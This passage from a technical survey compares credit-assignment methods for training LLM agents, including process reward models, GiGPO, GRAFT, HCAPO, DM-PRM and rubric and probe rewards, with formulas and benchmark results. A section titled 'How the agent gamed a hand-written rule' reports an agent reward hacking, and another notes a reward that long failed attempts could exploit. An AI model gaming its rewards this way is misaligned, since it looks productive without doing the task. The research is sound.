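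Here N is the number of attempts that contain the pair, t is the step at which the action occurred, and rᵢₖ is the reward at step k of attempt i, with k running from t to the end. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With a pass-or-fail reward and γ = 1, Q̂ is the share of those attempts that succeeded.

Second, a PRM learns to predict these averages by minimising

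−[ Q̂ log Q(s, a) + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − Q(s, a)) ]

This is the usual cross-entropy loss for yes-or-no labels, except that the label can be a fraction. If Q̂ = 0.625, the loss is lowest when the PRM predicts 0.625. Most histories occur only once, so their Q̂ reflects a single attempt and is too noisy for the PRM to simply memorise. The method assumes that the PRM can reduce this noise by learning what similar histories have in common.

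Third, the trainer updates the policy to maximise

E[ Q(s, a) ] − β KL(π ‖ πᵢ₋₁)

The KL term measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the previous policy. It keeps the new policy close to the previous one because the PRM was trained on the previous policy's attempts and may score unfamiliar ones incorrectly. Choudhury uses an online version of DPO for this stage, in which the policy generates two candidate actions and the PRM selects the better one. A new round then starts with new attempts and a new PRM, since training too long against the same PRM eventually lowers the real success rate.

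Choudhury used the 3-billion-parameter model Llama 3.2 for both the agent and the PRM. On unfamiliar ALFWorld games, the agent's success rate rose from 64.9% after imitation training to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. When the PRM also chose among 16 candidate actions at every turn, the final agent reached 91.0%. Choudhury compares this agent with prompted models such as GPT-4o, which reached 65.7%, but not with the same agent trained on the final reward alone, so the results show that the procedure works but not how much the step scores contributed. The number of attempts per round is also unclear, because Choudhury gives 10,000 in the description of the main experiment and 70,000 when reusing its first-round result.

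The first round was slow partly because the agent rarely tried good actions. When Choudhury kept the same PRM but took half of the training situations from an expert's attempts, the peak success rate rose from 73.9% to 82%. Prompting the agent to explore possible strategies raised it to 84%. A developer whose step rewards seem to have stopped helping should check what the agent is trying before rebuilding the PRM.

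Choudhury also trained a PRM on comparisons, by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pairs of actions that were recorded in the same state and whose values differed by at least a chosen margin. With 70,000 rollouts, this PRM performed about as well as one trained to predict absolute values. Comparing two actions should be easier than putting a number on each, but comparisons can only use states that the agent visited more than once. Choudhury suggests that the smaller dataset may have cancelled the advantage, so this experiment doesn't show which loss is better for equal amounts of data.

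With only 10,000 rollouts, the PRM's errors made training unstable. In one run, success fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury steadied training by mixing in advice from a reference policy μ, which succeeded 65.0% of the time:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

A^μ(s, a) is the advantage of taking action a in state s when the reference policy chooses all later actions. With α = 0.5, the success rate rose steadily to 82.0%, well above the reference policy's rate. However, the estimate of A^μ came from 70,000 attempts by the reference policy, so the method is mainly useful to developers who already have such data.

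### Comparing actions from the same state

The trainer can also compare steps directly, without a PRM. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, start with an ordinary GRPO group and look for states that occur more than once, either in different attempts or within the same attempt. Their method, GiGPO, compares the actions taken from each such state:

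A_step = (Rₜ − mean(R)) / F

Rₜ is the discounted final reward after the action, and the mean covers all actions taken from that state. F is either their standard deviation or simply 1. The combined advantage, as *State2State* (2026) gives it, is

A = A_attempt + ω × A_step

where A_attempt is the usual GRPO advantage and ω sets the weight of the step comparison.

Feng and colleagues give an example from a WebShop results page. One agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and succeeds. Another clicks "Next Page" and fails. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and if the first agent buys the right item immediately after opening it, the right click gets 0.9, the wrong click gets 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and "Next Page" gets 0. The ranking is sensible, but only the discount separates the right click from the wrong one. The wrong click still scores above the average of 0.54 because the agent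 recovered from it.

Yao, Fu and colleagues use more of the information in the same attempts. Their method, GRAFT, joins the attempts into a graph whose points are states and whose arrows are actions. Each final state has the value of its reward, and the trainer works backwards to give every earlier state u a value:

V(u) = Σₐ π̂(a | u) Σᵥ P̂(v | u, a) × γV(v)

π̂ is how often the agents chose action a in state u, and P̂ is how often that action led to state v. The advantage of a step from s to s′ is γV(s′) − V(s).

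The first section's four attempts to buy shades show the difference. In the only successful attempt, the agent went back from the wrong listing to the search page and tried the better query, "66 x 66 blackout shades". For simplicity, the table leaves out the discount and any division by standard deviation, and averages the credit for actions that occurred more than once.

| Action | GRPO | GiGPO's step score | GRAFT |
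|---|---|---|---|
| Search full description | +0.25 | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Search "66 x 66 blackout shades" | +0.08 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Go back from wrong listing | +0.75 | +0.50 | +0.13 |
| Buy from wrong listing | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.13 |
| Pick white | +0.75 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Pick grey | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

GiGPO ranks the worse query higher because one of the two attempts that used it succeeded, compared with one of three for the better query. But the worse query's one success happened only because the agent went back and searched again. In the graph, the search page is worth 1/4, the better query leads to a state worth 1/3, and the worse query, which is the full description, leads to a state worth 1/8. GiGPO would also rank the queries correctly with enough attempts, but GRAFT needs fewer because it combines the final outcomes of all attempts that passed through a state.

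The next table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including two other methods that share information between attempts.

| Method | Source of a step's credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Final reward of its own attempt | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | Final rewards after actions from the same state | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| SALT | Average GRPO advantage of attempts with the same transition | 87.3% | 75.2% |
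| GraphGPO | Shortest distance from a state to a success | 95.3% | 80.3% |
| GRAFT | Change in the value of the state | 98.4% | 82.8% |

These methods add little computation. Feng and colleagues report less than 0.002% extra time for GiGPO, and GRAFT's graph takes 0.43% of training time. Yao, Fu and colleagues copied the other methods' results from earlier papers, so the comparison is less controlled than it looks. GRAFT depends heavily on rescaling its advantages within each state. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing this rescaling reduced ALFWorld success from 96.1% to 71.3%, slightly below GRPO's 72.8%. On WebShop, the version without rescaling still beat GRPO by 16 points.

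ALFWorld and WebShop suit these methods because agents keep returning to the same rooms and pages. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested GiGPO on longer search tasks, matching steps that had identical observations. On GAIA's research questions, GiGPO scored 13.3%, compared with 34.3% for GRPO and 23.4% for the model before training. On BrowseComp-Plus, another set of hard search questions, it scored slightly lower than GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter model (26.1% against 27.7%) but higher with a 32-billion-parameter one (38.2% against 33.3%). Together with the cases where Zhu and colleagues found that other methods beat GiGPO, these results make it a poor default for open-ended tasks.

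Matching on the current page also ignores what the agent did earlier. An agent that has already rejected every listing on a results page has good reason to click "Next Page", but one that has just arrived may not. If the trainer puts both in the same group, the difference in their histories can distort the estimate of how much the click contributed. Including the history in the state solves this, but then states rarely match.

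Yin and colleagues used a looser match, pairing searches that returned largely the same documents. In their own method, the agent cites the earlier turns it considers important. Training increases the credit for cited turns that recur only in successful runs and the penalty for those that recur only in failed ones. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus reached 40.6% with the smaller model and 47.0% with the larger one. Part of the gain over GRPO comes from the agent summarising its history when the text grows too long. A method with summaries but no step credit reached 32.1% and 36.9%, respectively.

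### Learning from the change between steps

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, gave their method the same name as Choudhury's, but theirs gets its training targets in another way. Instead of averaging many endings, they use temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction using the predictions that follow it. They first calculate how much the prediction changes at each step:

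δₜ = rₜ + γQ(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

They then add up this change and the later ones, with decreasing weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The target for the step is Q̂ₜ = Âₜ + Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and the target for the last step is the actual final reward. λ, a setting between 0 and 1, controls how much the targets depend on what happened later in the attempt. For example, suppose γ = 1, λ = 0.5, and the PRM predicts 0.5 and 0.6 for the two steps before a successful final step. After the success, their targets are 0.65 and 0.8. One attempt therefore provides a target for every step, without extra rollouts from intermediate steps. However, errors in the PRM's predictions carry over into the targets, especially early in training.

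Xi and colleagues call the predicted chance of success a step's promise, and the change since the previous step its progress. Their loss covers both:

L = ½(Qₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β[ (Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁) ]²

The main tests used the PRM to guide search. The agent kept eight partial attempts at a time, tried eight actions from each, and continued with the eight that the PRM scored highest. With Qwen2.5-3B, this method scored 76.0 on WebShop, compared with 54.5 for a PRM trained on promise alone and 57.0 for an outcome reward model. On TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, the scores were 56.7, 44.3 and 43.3, in the same order. On BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid world, training on progress as well as promise raised the score by less than a point.

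Xi and colleagues also report that their PRM was more than eight times as compute-efficient as the alternatives. These tests show that the PRM is good at choosing among candidates, but they don't show that a policy can safely train against it. The search requires copying the environment mid-attempt, so it suits simulations such as WebShop better than live sites.

The progress term assumes that an action always has the same result, so that the value of the new state equals the value of the action that led to it. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success when it opens a listing, but the item is sold out, which cuts the chance to 10%. If the next action leaves the chance at 10%, its true advantage is 0, but its progress score is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, which penalizes it for the item being sold out. Something similar can happen in ALFWorld when an agent opens a drawer that turns out to be empty.

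### Dividing up the final reward

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, train a model to split the final reward among the steps. For each step it predicts a contribution ĉₜ, and training minimises

(Σₜ ĉₜ − R)²

so that the contributions in an attempt add up to its final reward. This is close to the procedure in Jia and colleagues' theorem, and it also needs attempts that combine the same steps differently to show which split is right.

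The training data came from ten attempts at each task by an agent that had learned to imitate experts. Wang and colleagues then trained the agent with PPO, using the reward

rₜ = ĉₜ + 0.5gₜ

where gₜ is 1 if the environment could carry out the action and 0 otherwise. With a 3-billion-parameter model, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld games was 79.1%, compared with 73.9% for PPO with the final reward alone. On the standard set of 134 games, that is a difference of seven games. Giving every step an equal share of the final reward, or a random reward, did no better than ordinary PPO, so the gain doesn't come merely from having a reward at every step.

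However, the learned contributions were no more useful than the simple check for executable actions. Using either one alone gave 77.6%. A developer whose environment reports failed commands should try that check before training a model to divide the reward.

The check can also reward a long failed attempt more than a short successful one. Without a discount, a successful ten-step attempt receives about 1 from its contributions and up to 5 from the check, while a failed attempt with 30 executable actions receives about 15. Wang and colleagues don't report agents exploiting this, but such a large reward per step needs close monitoring.

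The published comparison also makes SPA-RL look stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues list Choudhury's method at 73.9%, which matches its first-round result overall and in every task category, but the third round reached 88.1%. SPA-RL's advantage over ordinary PPO was largest in games that took 25 to 29 steps, where it completed 25% more games. It completed fewer than PPO in games of up to four steps, which probably need little help with credit assignment.

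### Looking back from a success

An action that contributed to a success should look more likely once we know that the attempt succeeded. Hindsight methods measure this with the ratio

ρₜ = h(aₜ | sₜ, s_final) / π(aₜ | sₜ)

where h is the probability of the action given the final state, and π is its ordinary probability. For a pass-or-fail task, if the final state shows only that the attempt succeeded, Bayes' rule makes this ratio equal to Q(s, a) / V(s). On the page for the right shades, treating the average rewards as success rates, picking the size gets 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 and buying at once gets 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

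Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate the ratio with the agent's own language model. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and calculates how probable the model then finds each action that it took. The estimated value of a step is

Qₜ = ρₜ × γ^(T−t) × R

They normalise this value over the group and add it, with a weight, to the usual GRPO advantage. The model only has to score existing text, so this takes about 8.3% of training time. (iStar, which learns from preference pairs, also gets step rewards from a ratio of probabilities, but it compares two models.)

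Qwen2.5-7B trained with HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld games and 73.8% of WebShop tasks. HCAPO clearly beat GRPO, but its lead over GiGPO was at most one point, which is within the variation between runs. Agents trained with HCAPO also took fewer steps on WebShop, averaging about 5.8 compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

HCAPO's main weakness is how it calculates ρ. It divides an action's hindsight probability by the average hindsight probability of all actions in the attempt, rather than by the action's ordinary probability. Suppose that knowing about the success raises the probability of picking the right size from 0.60 to 0.84, while the final click on "Buy" has a probability of 0.95 either way. The true ratios are 1.4 and 1. If these were the only two steps, HCAPO would divide both hindsight probabilities by their average, 0.895, and get 0.94 and 1.06, giving the click more credit than the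 choice of size. Tan and colleagues limit the effect of this error by removing negative hindsight scores from successful attempts.

HCAPO provides little information about which step caused a failure, because a failed attempt has R = 0, which makes the hindsight value of every step zero. Tan and colleagues add that small models may judge past actions less precisely, and that including the outcome in the prompt gives the model an input unlike those it receives when acting.

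## Scoring steps with human labels, judges and rubrics

A person or a model can also judge a step directly, by reading the agent's action and its result. This doesn't require a successful attempt for comparison, so it can separate useful steps from useless ones even when every attempt at a task fails. The quality of the judgement depends on what the judge knows and what question the developer asks.

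### Four questions about one step

Suppose an agent looking for 66 x 66 inch blackout shades opens a listing whose title matches the request. The product page then shows that the shades don't come in that size. A judge could answer four questions about the click that opened the listing.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was the step correct? | Yes | The title matched, and the sizes appear only on the product page |
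| Did it make progress? | Arguably not | The agent can't buy these shades, though it has ruled out one listing |
| Did it follow the rule that an action must have an effect? | Yes | A new page opened |
| Will the task now succeed? | It depends on the agent | Some agents go back and search again, and others buy the wrong shades |

A single attempt doesn't show what the agent usually does after opening a wrong listing, so rollouts give a better estimate of the chance of success than a judge that reads only one attempt. Judges are more useful for scoring correctness and progress. But rewarding correctness alone can lead to endless browsing, and a strict definition of progress penalises the exploration that many tasks require. Rules are the easiest to check, but the experiments below show that an agent can easily satisfy them without helping the task.

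### Human labels

People can answer any of these questions, but slowly. To judge one line of analysis code, an annotator may have to open the data file and rerun the code. Developers therefore tend to have people check a model's labels.

In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that answer questions by writing and running code on data files. One language model first reviewed the steps and described the errors it found. Human experts checked the resulting error categories, which a second model then used as examples when assigning the final scores. In 100 spot checks, the model's labels agreed with the experts' 86% of the time. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 93%. If errors were independent, all the labels in a ten-step attempt would be right only 22% of the time. Many of the errors were probably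 mild, because the labels had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.83. This measure gives more weight to large disagreements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning chance.

### What general judges miss

Qiu and colleagues built this dataset because existing PRMs had done badly on data analysis. They had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model generate up to 16 attempts at each task in the DABStep benchmark, then used each of six PRMs to choose the best one. The most common answer, which can be found without a PRM, was right on 38.0% of tasks, while the PRMs' choices were right on 23.6% to 34.2%. Four of the six PRMs did worse when choosing from 16 attempts than from four, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad attempt that the PRM overrates.

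Qiu and colleagues found two kinds of mistake:

- **Missed silent errors.** Some code runs without an error message but gives the wrong result. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a map and saved the picture. The zone was missing from the picture, but the PRM scored the step as correct.
- **Penalties for exploration.** An agent that hasn't yet seen a file may guess the name of a column, get an error message, and use the message to find the right name. The PRMs gave such steps low scores even in attempts that ended with the right answer.

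Qiu and colleagues trained DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter PRM, to catch silent errors by running its own code on the agent's files before scoring a step. They used three scores to protect exploration: 1 for a sound step, 0.5 for an error the agent can correct, and 0 for one that leads to a dead end. DataPRM's choices were right on 40.9% of tasks, compared with 38.9% for a version that could only reason about the text. Running code and including the middle score therefore gained a combined total of about nine tasks out of 450. DataPRM used about three times as many tokens per check as GenPRM, a text-only PRM with eight times as many parameters.

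In reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with DataPRM did better than one trained on the outcome alone, reaching 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench. Qiu and colleagues averaged the step scores over each attempt before running GRPO, so every step in an attempt got the same advantage. The result supports using DataPRM to rank attempts, but it doesn't test whether it helps to credit steps individually.

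Simple penalties can discourage exploration too. *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions by querying a database of facts. Its developers subtracted 0.2 from the reward, up to a total of 0.5, each time the agent queried a relation it hadn't yet seen in any result or sent a query that ran for 300 seconds without finishing. The penalties lowered the agent's final performance, even when the developers applied them only in the second stage of training. Both behaviours look clearly bad, but the developers suspect that penalising them discouraged attempts that would eventually have found the answer.

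### One yes/no question per step

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) obtains step scores without step labels or training a PRM. Its method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial decision model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities instead of text. For each attempt, the trainer sends the model the task and a log of every action and its result, and asks whether each step made progress toward completing the task. Under the ALFWorld question, useful new moves count as progress, such as opening an unsearched place that could hold a needed object. Repeats, actions with no effect, and returns to searched places without a reason don't count.

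The trainer then turns the probability p for each step into a credit and adds it to the usual GRPO advantage:

c = (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

A = A_GRPO + w × c

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of all steps in the group's attempts, and w sets the weight of the credit. The minimum of 0.1 prevents the formula from magnifying differences when all the scores are close together. If μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.2, for example, a move to a new room location that scores 0.48 gets a credit of +1.65, and a command with no effect that scores 0.06 gets −0.45.

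The credit matters most at the start of training. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which succeeded on 7.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 4.4% of WebShop tasks before training. In the first iteration, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups, so GRPO could learn nothing about those tasks from the outcomes. The decision model's scores still varied within these groups. In the nine failed ALFWorld groups, steps that went somewhere new, or opened or handled an object, made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the steps in the top tenth by credit.

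The next table gives success rates after 150 iterations, with the standard deviation across runs. Fan and colleagues also added their credit to GiGPO and GraphGPO, which already compare steps using the outcomes of attempts that share states.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 ± 3.6 | 63.7 ± 8.6 | 59.1 ± 1.0 |
| GRPO + DM-PRM | 90.0 ± 3.4 | 92.9 ± 1.4 | 72.2 ± 0.7 |
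| GiGPO | 86.3 ± 3.1 | 86.6 ± 1.1 | 66.1 ± 7.6 |
| GiGPO + DM-PRM | 91.3 ± 3.1 | 93.5 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 4.1 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 (one run) | 88.3 (one run) | 73.8 ± 3.3 |
| GraphGPO + DM-PRM | 94.0 ± 1.3 | 93.6 ± 4.0 | 75.9 ± 2.2 |

The gains over GRPO are far larger than the variation between runs. Adding the credit to GiGPO or GraphGPO raised scores by 5 to 7 points on ALFWorld and by 2 to 3.5 points on WebShop, where the gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. The judge and the shared states therefore seem to provide much of the same information.

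Agents trained with DM-PRM also explored more than those trained with GRPO. On ALFWorld, 38% of their steps went to new places and 24% went back to old ones, compared with 14% and 43% for GRPO. GiGPO agents were faster, solving 63% of the games in familiar rooms within ten steps, compared with 53% for GRPO with DM-PRM. GiGPO discounts later rewards, which favours short routes, while DM-PRM scores each step on its own.

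Scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 for a whole ALFWorld run. On four collections of reasoning errors, the decision model cost $0.06 to $0.73 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $11 to $27 for a large language model judge (Claude Sonnet 5). This comparison covers only price and speed. Benchmarks for judges can measure whether the cheaper judge is as accurate.

The experiments used one small agent and one closed judge, which its owner could change or withdraw. The WebShop test was also easier than it looks, because 91% of its requests appeared in the training data. In a comparison that kept the two sets apart, Fan and colleagues found that success rose from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run of each method.

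### Which steps to compare

At first, the same formula made the WebShop agent worse at its task. In a pilot run, attempts that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three iterations.

| Environment | Average of all steps | Actions that scored above it | Actions that scored below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.15 | Using a lamp (0.45), opening something (0.40), taking an object (0.37), putting it down (0.37), heating, cooling or cleaning it (0.35), going somewhere (0.26) | Closing something (0.12), looking or examining (0.09), commands with no effect (0.06) |
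| WebShop | 0.20 | Returning to the search page (0.47), searching (0.46), opening a product (0.25), turning a page (0.24) | Selecting an option (0.18), opening a details page (0.13), buying (0.08), clicks with no effect (0.06) |

An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong product, so most purchases deserved the low scores the decision model gave them. But the formula compared purchases with searches, which are much easier to do well. Purchases therefore got negative credit on average, and the agent learned to browse instead, even though it can't succeed without buying something.

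Fan and colleagues fixed this by replacing μ with the mean score of steps of the same kind, such as all the group's purchases from a product page. Suppose one purchase scores 0.04 and another 0.12, with σ = 0.2. Using the mean of all steps (μ = 0.20) gives them −0.8 and −0.4, so training discourages both. Using the mean of the two purchases (μ = 0.08) gives −0.2 and +0.2, so training favours the better purchase without discouraging buying as a whole. The agent then has to learn from the final outcome when to search and when to buy.

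Fan and colleagues count each click that has no effect as the most common kind of action on its page, so the trainer compares a dead click on a results page with clicks that open products. If it compared dead clicks only with one another, their average credit would be zero and the agent would not learn to stop making them. However, if a group contains only one purchase, the method compares it only with itself and gives it no credit.

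Before changing the model, a developer can find out which comparison a new environment needs by running one iteration of attempts, scoring the steps, and comparing the average score for each kind of action with the overall average. If the actions that complete a task score above the overall average, as in ALFWorld, comparing all steps together trains the agent to favor them. If they score below it, as selecting options and buying do in WebShop, the environment needs comparisons between steps of the same kind.

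Repeating this check during training would be sensible because the averages change. By iteration 17 of one ALFWorld run, the overall average had risen from 0.15 to 0.28, while the average for putting an object down had fallen from 0.37 to 0.33. If the gap between them had closed, the formula would have started to discourage a step that most of the tasks require.

Fan and colleagues also had to adjust the weight w. They used w = 1 for ALFWorld, but on WebShop this made the agent put off buying, so they reduced it to 0.3. They rewrote the WebShop question after the first pilot runs. The judge needs no training, but setting it up for a new environment can still take several trial runs. Even a well-tuned credit can change which policy is best, because it isn't potential-based shaping.

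### How the agent gamed a hand-written rule

To test whether any step score would work, Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a rule. A step scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect, or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. They standardised these scores and added them to GRPO in the same way.

The agent quickly stopped taking actions with no effect, and its success rate rose for about ten iterations. But it also learned to look around, check what it was carrying and examine objects. These commands return some text, so they satisfied the rule without helping the task. After 60 iterations, the agent succeeded in 11.4% of games in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for GRPO with DM-PRM. Each figure comes from a single run. DM-PRM scored commands like looking around near zero, and under it their share of steps fell from 23% to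 3%.

In SPA-RL, Wang and colleagues got better results on ALFWorld with a similar reward for executable actions. Their agent had already been trained to imitate experts, which may have made it less likely to repeat useless actions. A developer who starts with a simple reward rule should count how often the agent takes each kind of action, because in the other experiment useless actions spread while the success rate was still rising.

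### A judge that knows the outcome

In DM-PRM, the decision model reads a log that ends with whether the attempt succeeded. This helps the model detect when a plausible product was the wrong one, but it also means the scores aren't independent of the outcome check.

On ALFWorld, the scores reflected more than whether the attempt succeeded. Over the first 25 iterations of one run, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores, and the outcome of the attempt explained 7%. Actions with no effect scored equally low in successful and failed attempts.

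The outcome probably has more influence on WebShop, where the question includes an instruction for the decision model to use it: if the purchase matched the request, treat the product as the right one to open and the selected options as correct. If the outcome check wrongly passes a purchase, it can therefore cause errors in the scores of several earlier steps. A developer who wants step scores because the outcome check is unreliable should leave the outcome out of the log.

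The WebShop question also leaves unclear whether clicking the wrong listing from the start of this section counts as progress. It includes clicks on a result that "plausibly matches" but excludes clicks on a product that doesn't match. The shades fit both descriptions because their title matched but their size didn't. A developer can find such cases by writing out a few borderline steps and checking whether the question has only one answer for each.

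### Rubrics written as code

A rubric breaks a judgement into a list of separate criteria. In the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, a language model writes 15 yes/no conditions for each environment before training starts. From then on, ordinary code checks them after every step, so training needs no calls to a judge. The conditions come in three groups of five:

- Evidence conditions reward new information, such as a product page that shows a requested attribute.
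- Execution conditions reward completed parts of the task, such as selecting a requested option.
- Invalidity conditions penalise malformed, unavailable or repeated actions, and purchases made too early.

An agent could collect points by meeting the same condition repeatedly, so TRCA splits the reward into two parts. It gives one part every time a step meets a condition, and the other, which has a weight of 0.8, only the first time in an attempt. If a condition is worth 0.2 points, the first step that meets it earns all 0.2, and each later one earns 0.04 unless an invalidity condition applies. Rewarding only the first time would remove the points for repeats, but it lowered ALFWorld success from 92.0% to 88.3%.

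With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, TRCA succeeded on 92.0% of ALFWorld games and 78.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.9% and 71.4% for GRPO. We can't tell from these results whether TRCA is better than DM-PRM, because the GRPO baselines differ by about 12 points on each benchmark. The GRPO agent that Fan and colleagues trained from the same model reached only 66.3% on ALFWorld and 59.1% on WebShop.

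Zhang and colleagues also report that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts carried a useful signal. That figure is generous because it counts any action the environment could carry out, including those of an ALFWorld agent that just keeps looking around. The hand-written rule has the same loophole. TRCA's actual reward is stricter and gives points only for evidence or completed parts of the task.

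Because the conditions never use the final outcome, TRCA suits tasks whose outcome check is unreliable. However, the code must be able to read the environment's state, which is simple for WebShop's pages and options but much harder for a free-form research report.

### Rubrics written for each step

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to write a new rubric of three criteria for every step. A criterion for an early search might be whether the query names the right person, and one for the final answer might be whether the evidence supports it. The model scores the step on each criterion from −1 to 1, and the step score is the average.

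ARCO trains this rubric model alongside the agent so that it can adapt as the agent's mistakes change. This stage has no correct step labels, so ARCO, like SPA-RL, trains the model to give step scores that add up to the attempt's final reward. The agent's advantage at each step is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, minus the average of that sum for steps at the same position. ARCO therefore compares first searches with other first searches and final answers with other final answers, much as DM-PRM compares purchases with other purchases.

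Tian and colleagues tested ARCO with two small agents on three sets of questions that require combining several documents. In all six combinations of agent and question set, ARCO gave more exactly correct answers than every alternative, beating the best of them by 0.8 to 2.8 points, or 4 to 14 of the 500 test questions. Three other methods used a fixed judge and a rubric to score whole attempts. In five of the six combinations, all three did worse than both methods that trained the agent only on whether its final answer was right, so adding a rubric is not in itself an improvement.

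The text of the rubric seems to matter in ARCO. On HotpotQA, one of the three question sets, removing the text lowered the larger agent's exact match from 42.8% to 39.8%, and using the same three criteria for every step lowered it to 38.0%. Tian and colleagues also gave another model a rubric and four actions from the same attempt, and asked it which action the rubric was for. The model chose correctly 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, so many rubrics were too general to identify their step.

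Readable criteria also don't guarantee that the score follows from them. The rubric model first learns to imitate a stronger model's rubrics and scores, but after that it is trained only to make the scores add up correctly. A developer who wants to use the rubrics to explain the agent's rewards should check some scores against their criteria by hand. ARCO also has to run and train this second model at every step, although a rubric model with 0.6 billion parameters worked as well as one with 4 billion.

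### Rubrics for whole attempts

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) generates a rubric for each software bug the agent has to fix. The rubric lists the files and functions that probably need attention, the kind of change to expect, and limits on wasted steps. During reinforcement learning, the scoring model rates only the completed attempt, although the abstract describes this as feedback on intermediate steps. GRPO then gives every step in the attempt the same advantage, so SWE-TRACE rewards a better process but doesn't assign credit to individual steps.

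The rubric score s runs from 0 to 1, and Han and colleagues combine it with the result of the software's tests:

- If the tests fail, the reward is (1 − γ) × s.
- If the tests pass, the reward is γ + (1 − γ) × s.

γ lies between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.7, for example, failed attempts earn at most 0.3 and successful ones at least 0.7, so a tidy failure can never beat a messy success. This protection works only in groups that contain a success. If every attempt fails, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the factor 1 − γ, and the rubric alone decides what the agent learns.

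Training with the rubric raised the share of bugs fixed from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter agent and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one, compared with training on test results alone. The agents fixed 12 to 14 more bugs out of 500 and used about 10% fewer tokens per bug.

Han and colleagues score single steps when they run the finished agent. The agent proposes several actions, and the scoring model picks the most promising one before any are executed. This raised the larger agent's result to 71.2%, but increased the time per bug from 22 to 37 minutes.

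### Reading the agent's own activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The agent computes these activations anyway, so a probe can score each step with almost no extra compute. Probes usually read the model's hidden states, which are the numbers that represent the text so far at each layer. Kim, In and colleagues (2026) found in *PAIR* that these probes have a serious problem, because they mainly detect whether a step fits with what came before.

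That works as long as the earlier steps are right. But suppose a shopping agent asked to buy 66-inch shades wrongly notes that the request was for 60-inch ones. The wrong size then fits the agent's history better than the right one. Kim and colleagues tested such cases with a set of steps that either continued an earlier mistake or corrected it. The hidden-state probes did no better than chance, and often worse, so using them as rewards would teach an agent to stick to its mistakes.

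Probes that read attention, which shows which parts of the text the model is using, were less accurate when the history had no mistakes, but their accuracy fell much less after a mistake. PAIR combines the two kinds of probe. One scores how well the step fits the history, and the other uses attention patterns to correct that score. On ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use online software services, PAIR ranked a correct step above an incorrect one 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple hidden-state probe.

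Kim and colleagues then used the scores to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. The table gives success rates on ToolBench and on GTA, a smaller set of tool-use tasks.

| Source of reward | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| Simple hidden-state probe | 13.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 23.9% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 24.9% | 45.0% |

PAIR's lead over the judge comes partly from an adjustment that raises a step's reward when the step scores better than those before it. Without this adjustment, PAIR reached 23.0% and 41.5%, slightly below the judge. Its main advantage is therefore that it takes less compute, since the judge needs a separate call for every step.

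PAIR needs labelled steps once, before training. Kim and colleagues made many of theirs by having GPT-4o-mini insert mistakes into good attempts, and an agent's real mistakes may look different. PAIR still did well on kinds of inserted mistake that they had left out of its training. The probe may also become less accurate, because it stays fixed while training changes the model whose activations it reads, so a developer should test it again on freshly labelled steps as training proceeds.

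## Learning step rewards from preference pairs

Judging which of two attempts went better is often easier than scoring every step. When one attempt at a task succeeds and another fails, an outcome check can rank them without extra labeling. A trainer can turn these comparisons into step rewards, although comparing whole attempts doesn't show which step made one better.

### Step pairs and trajectory pairs

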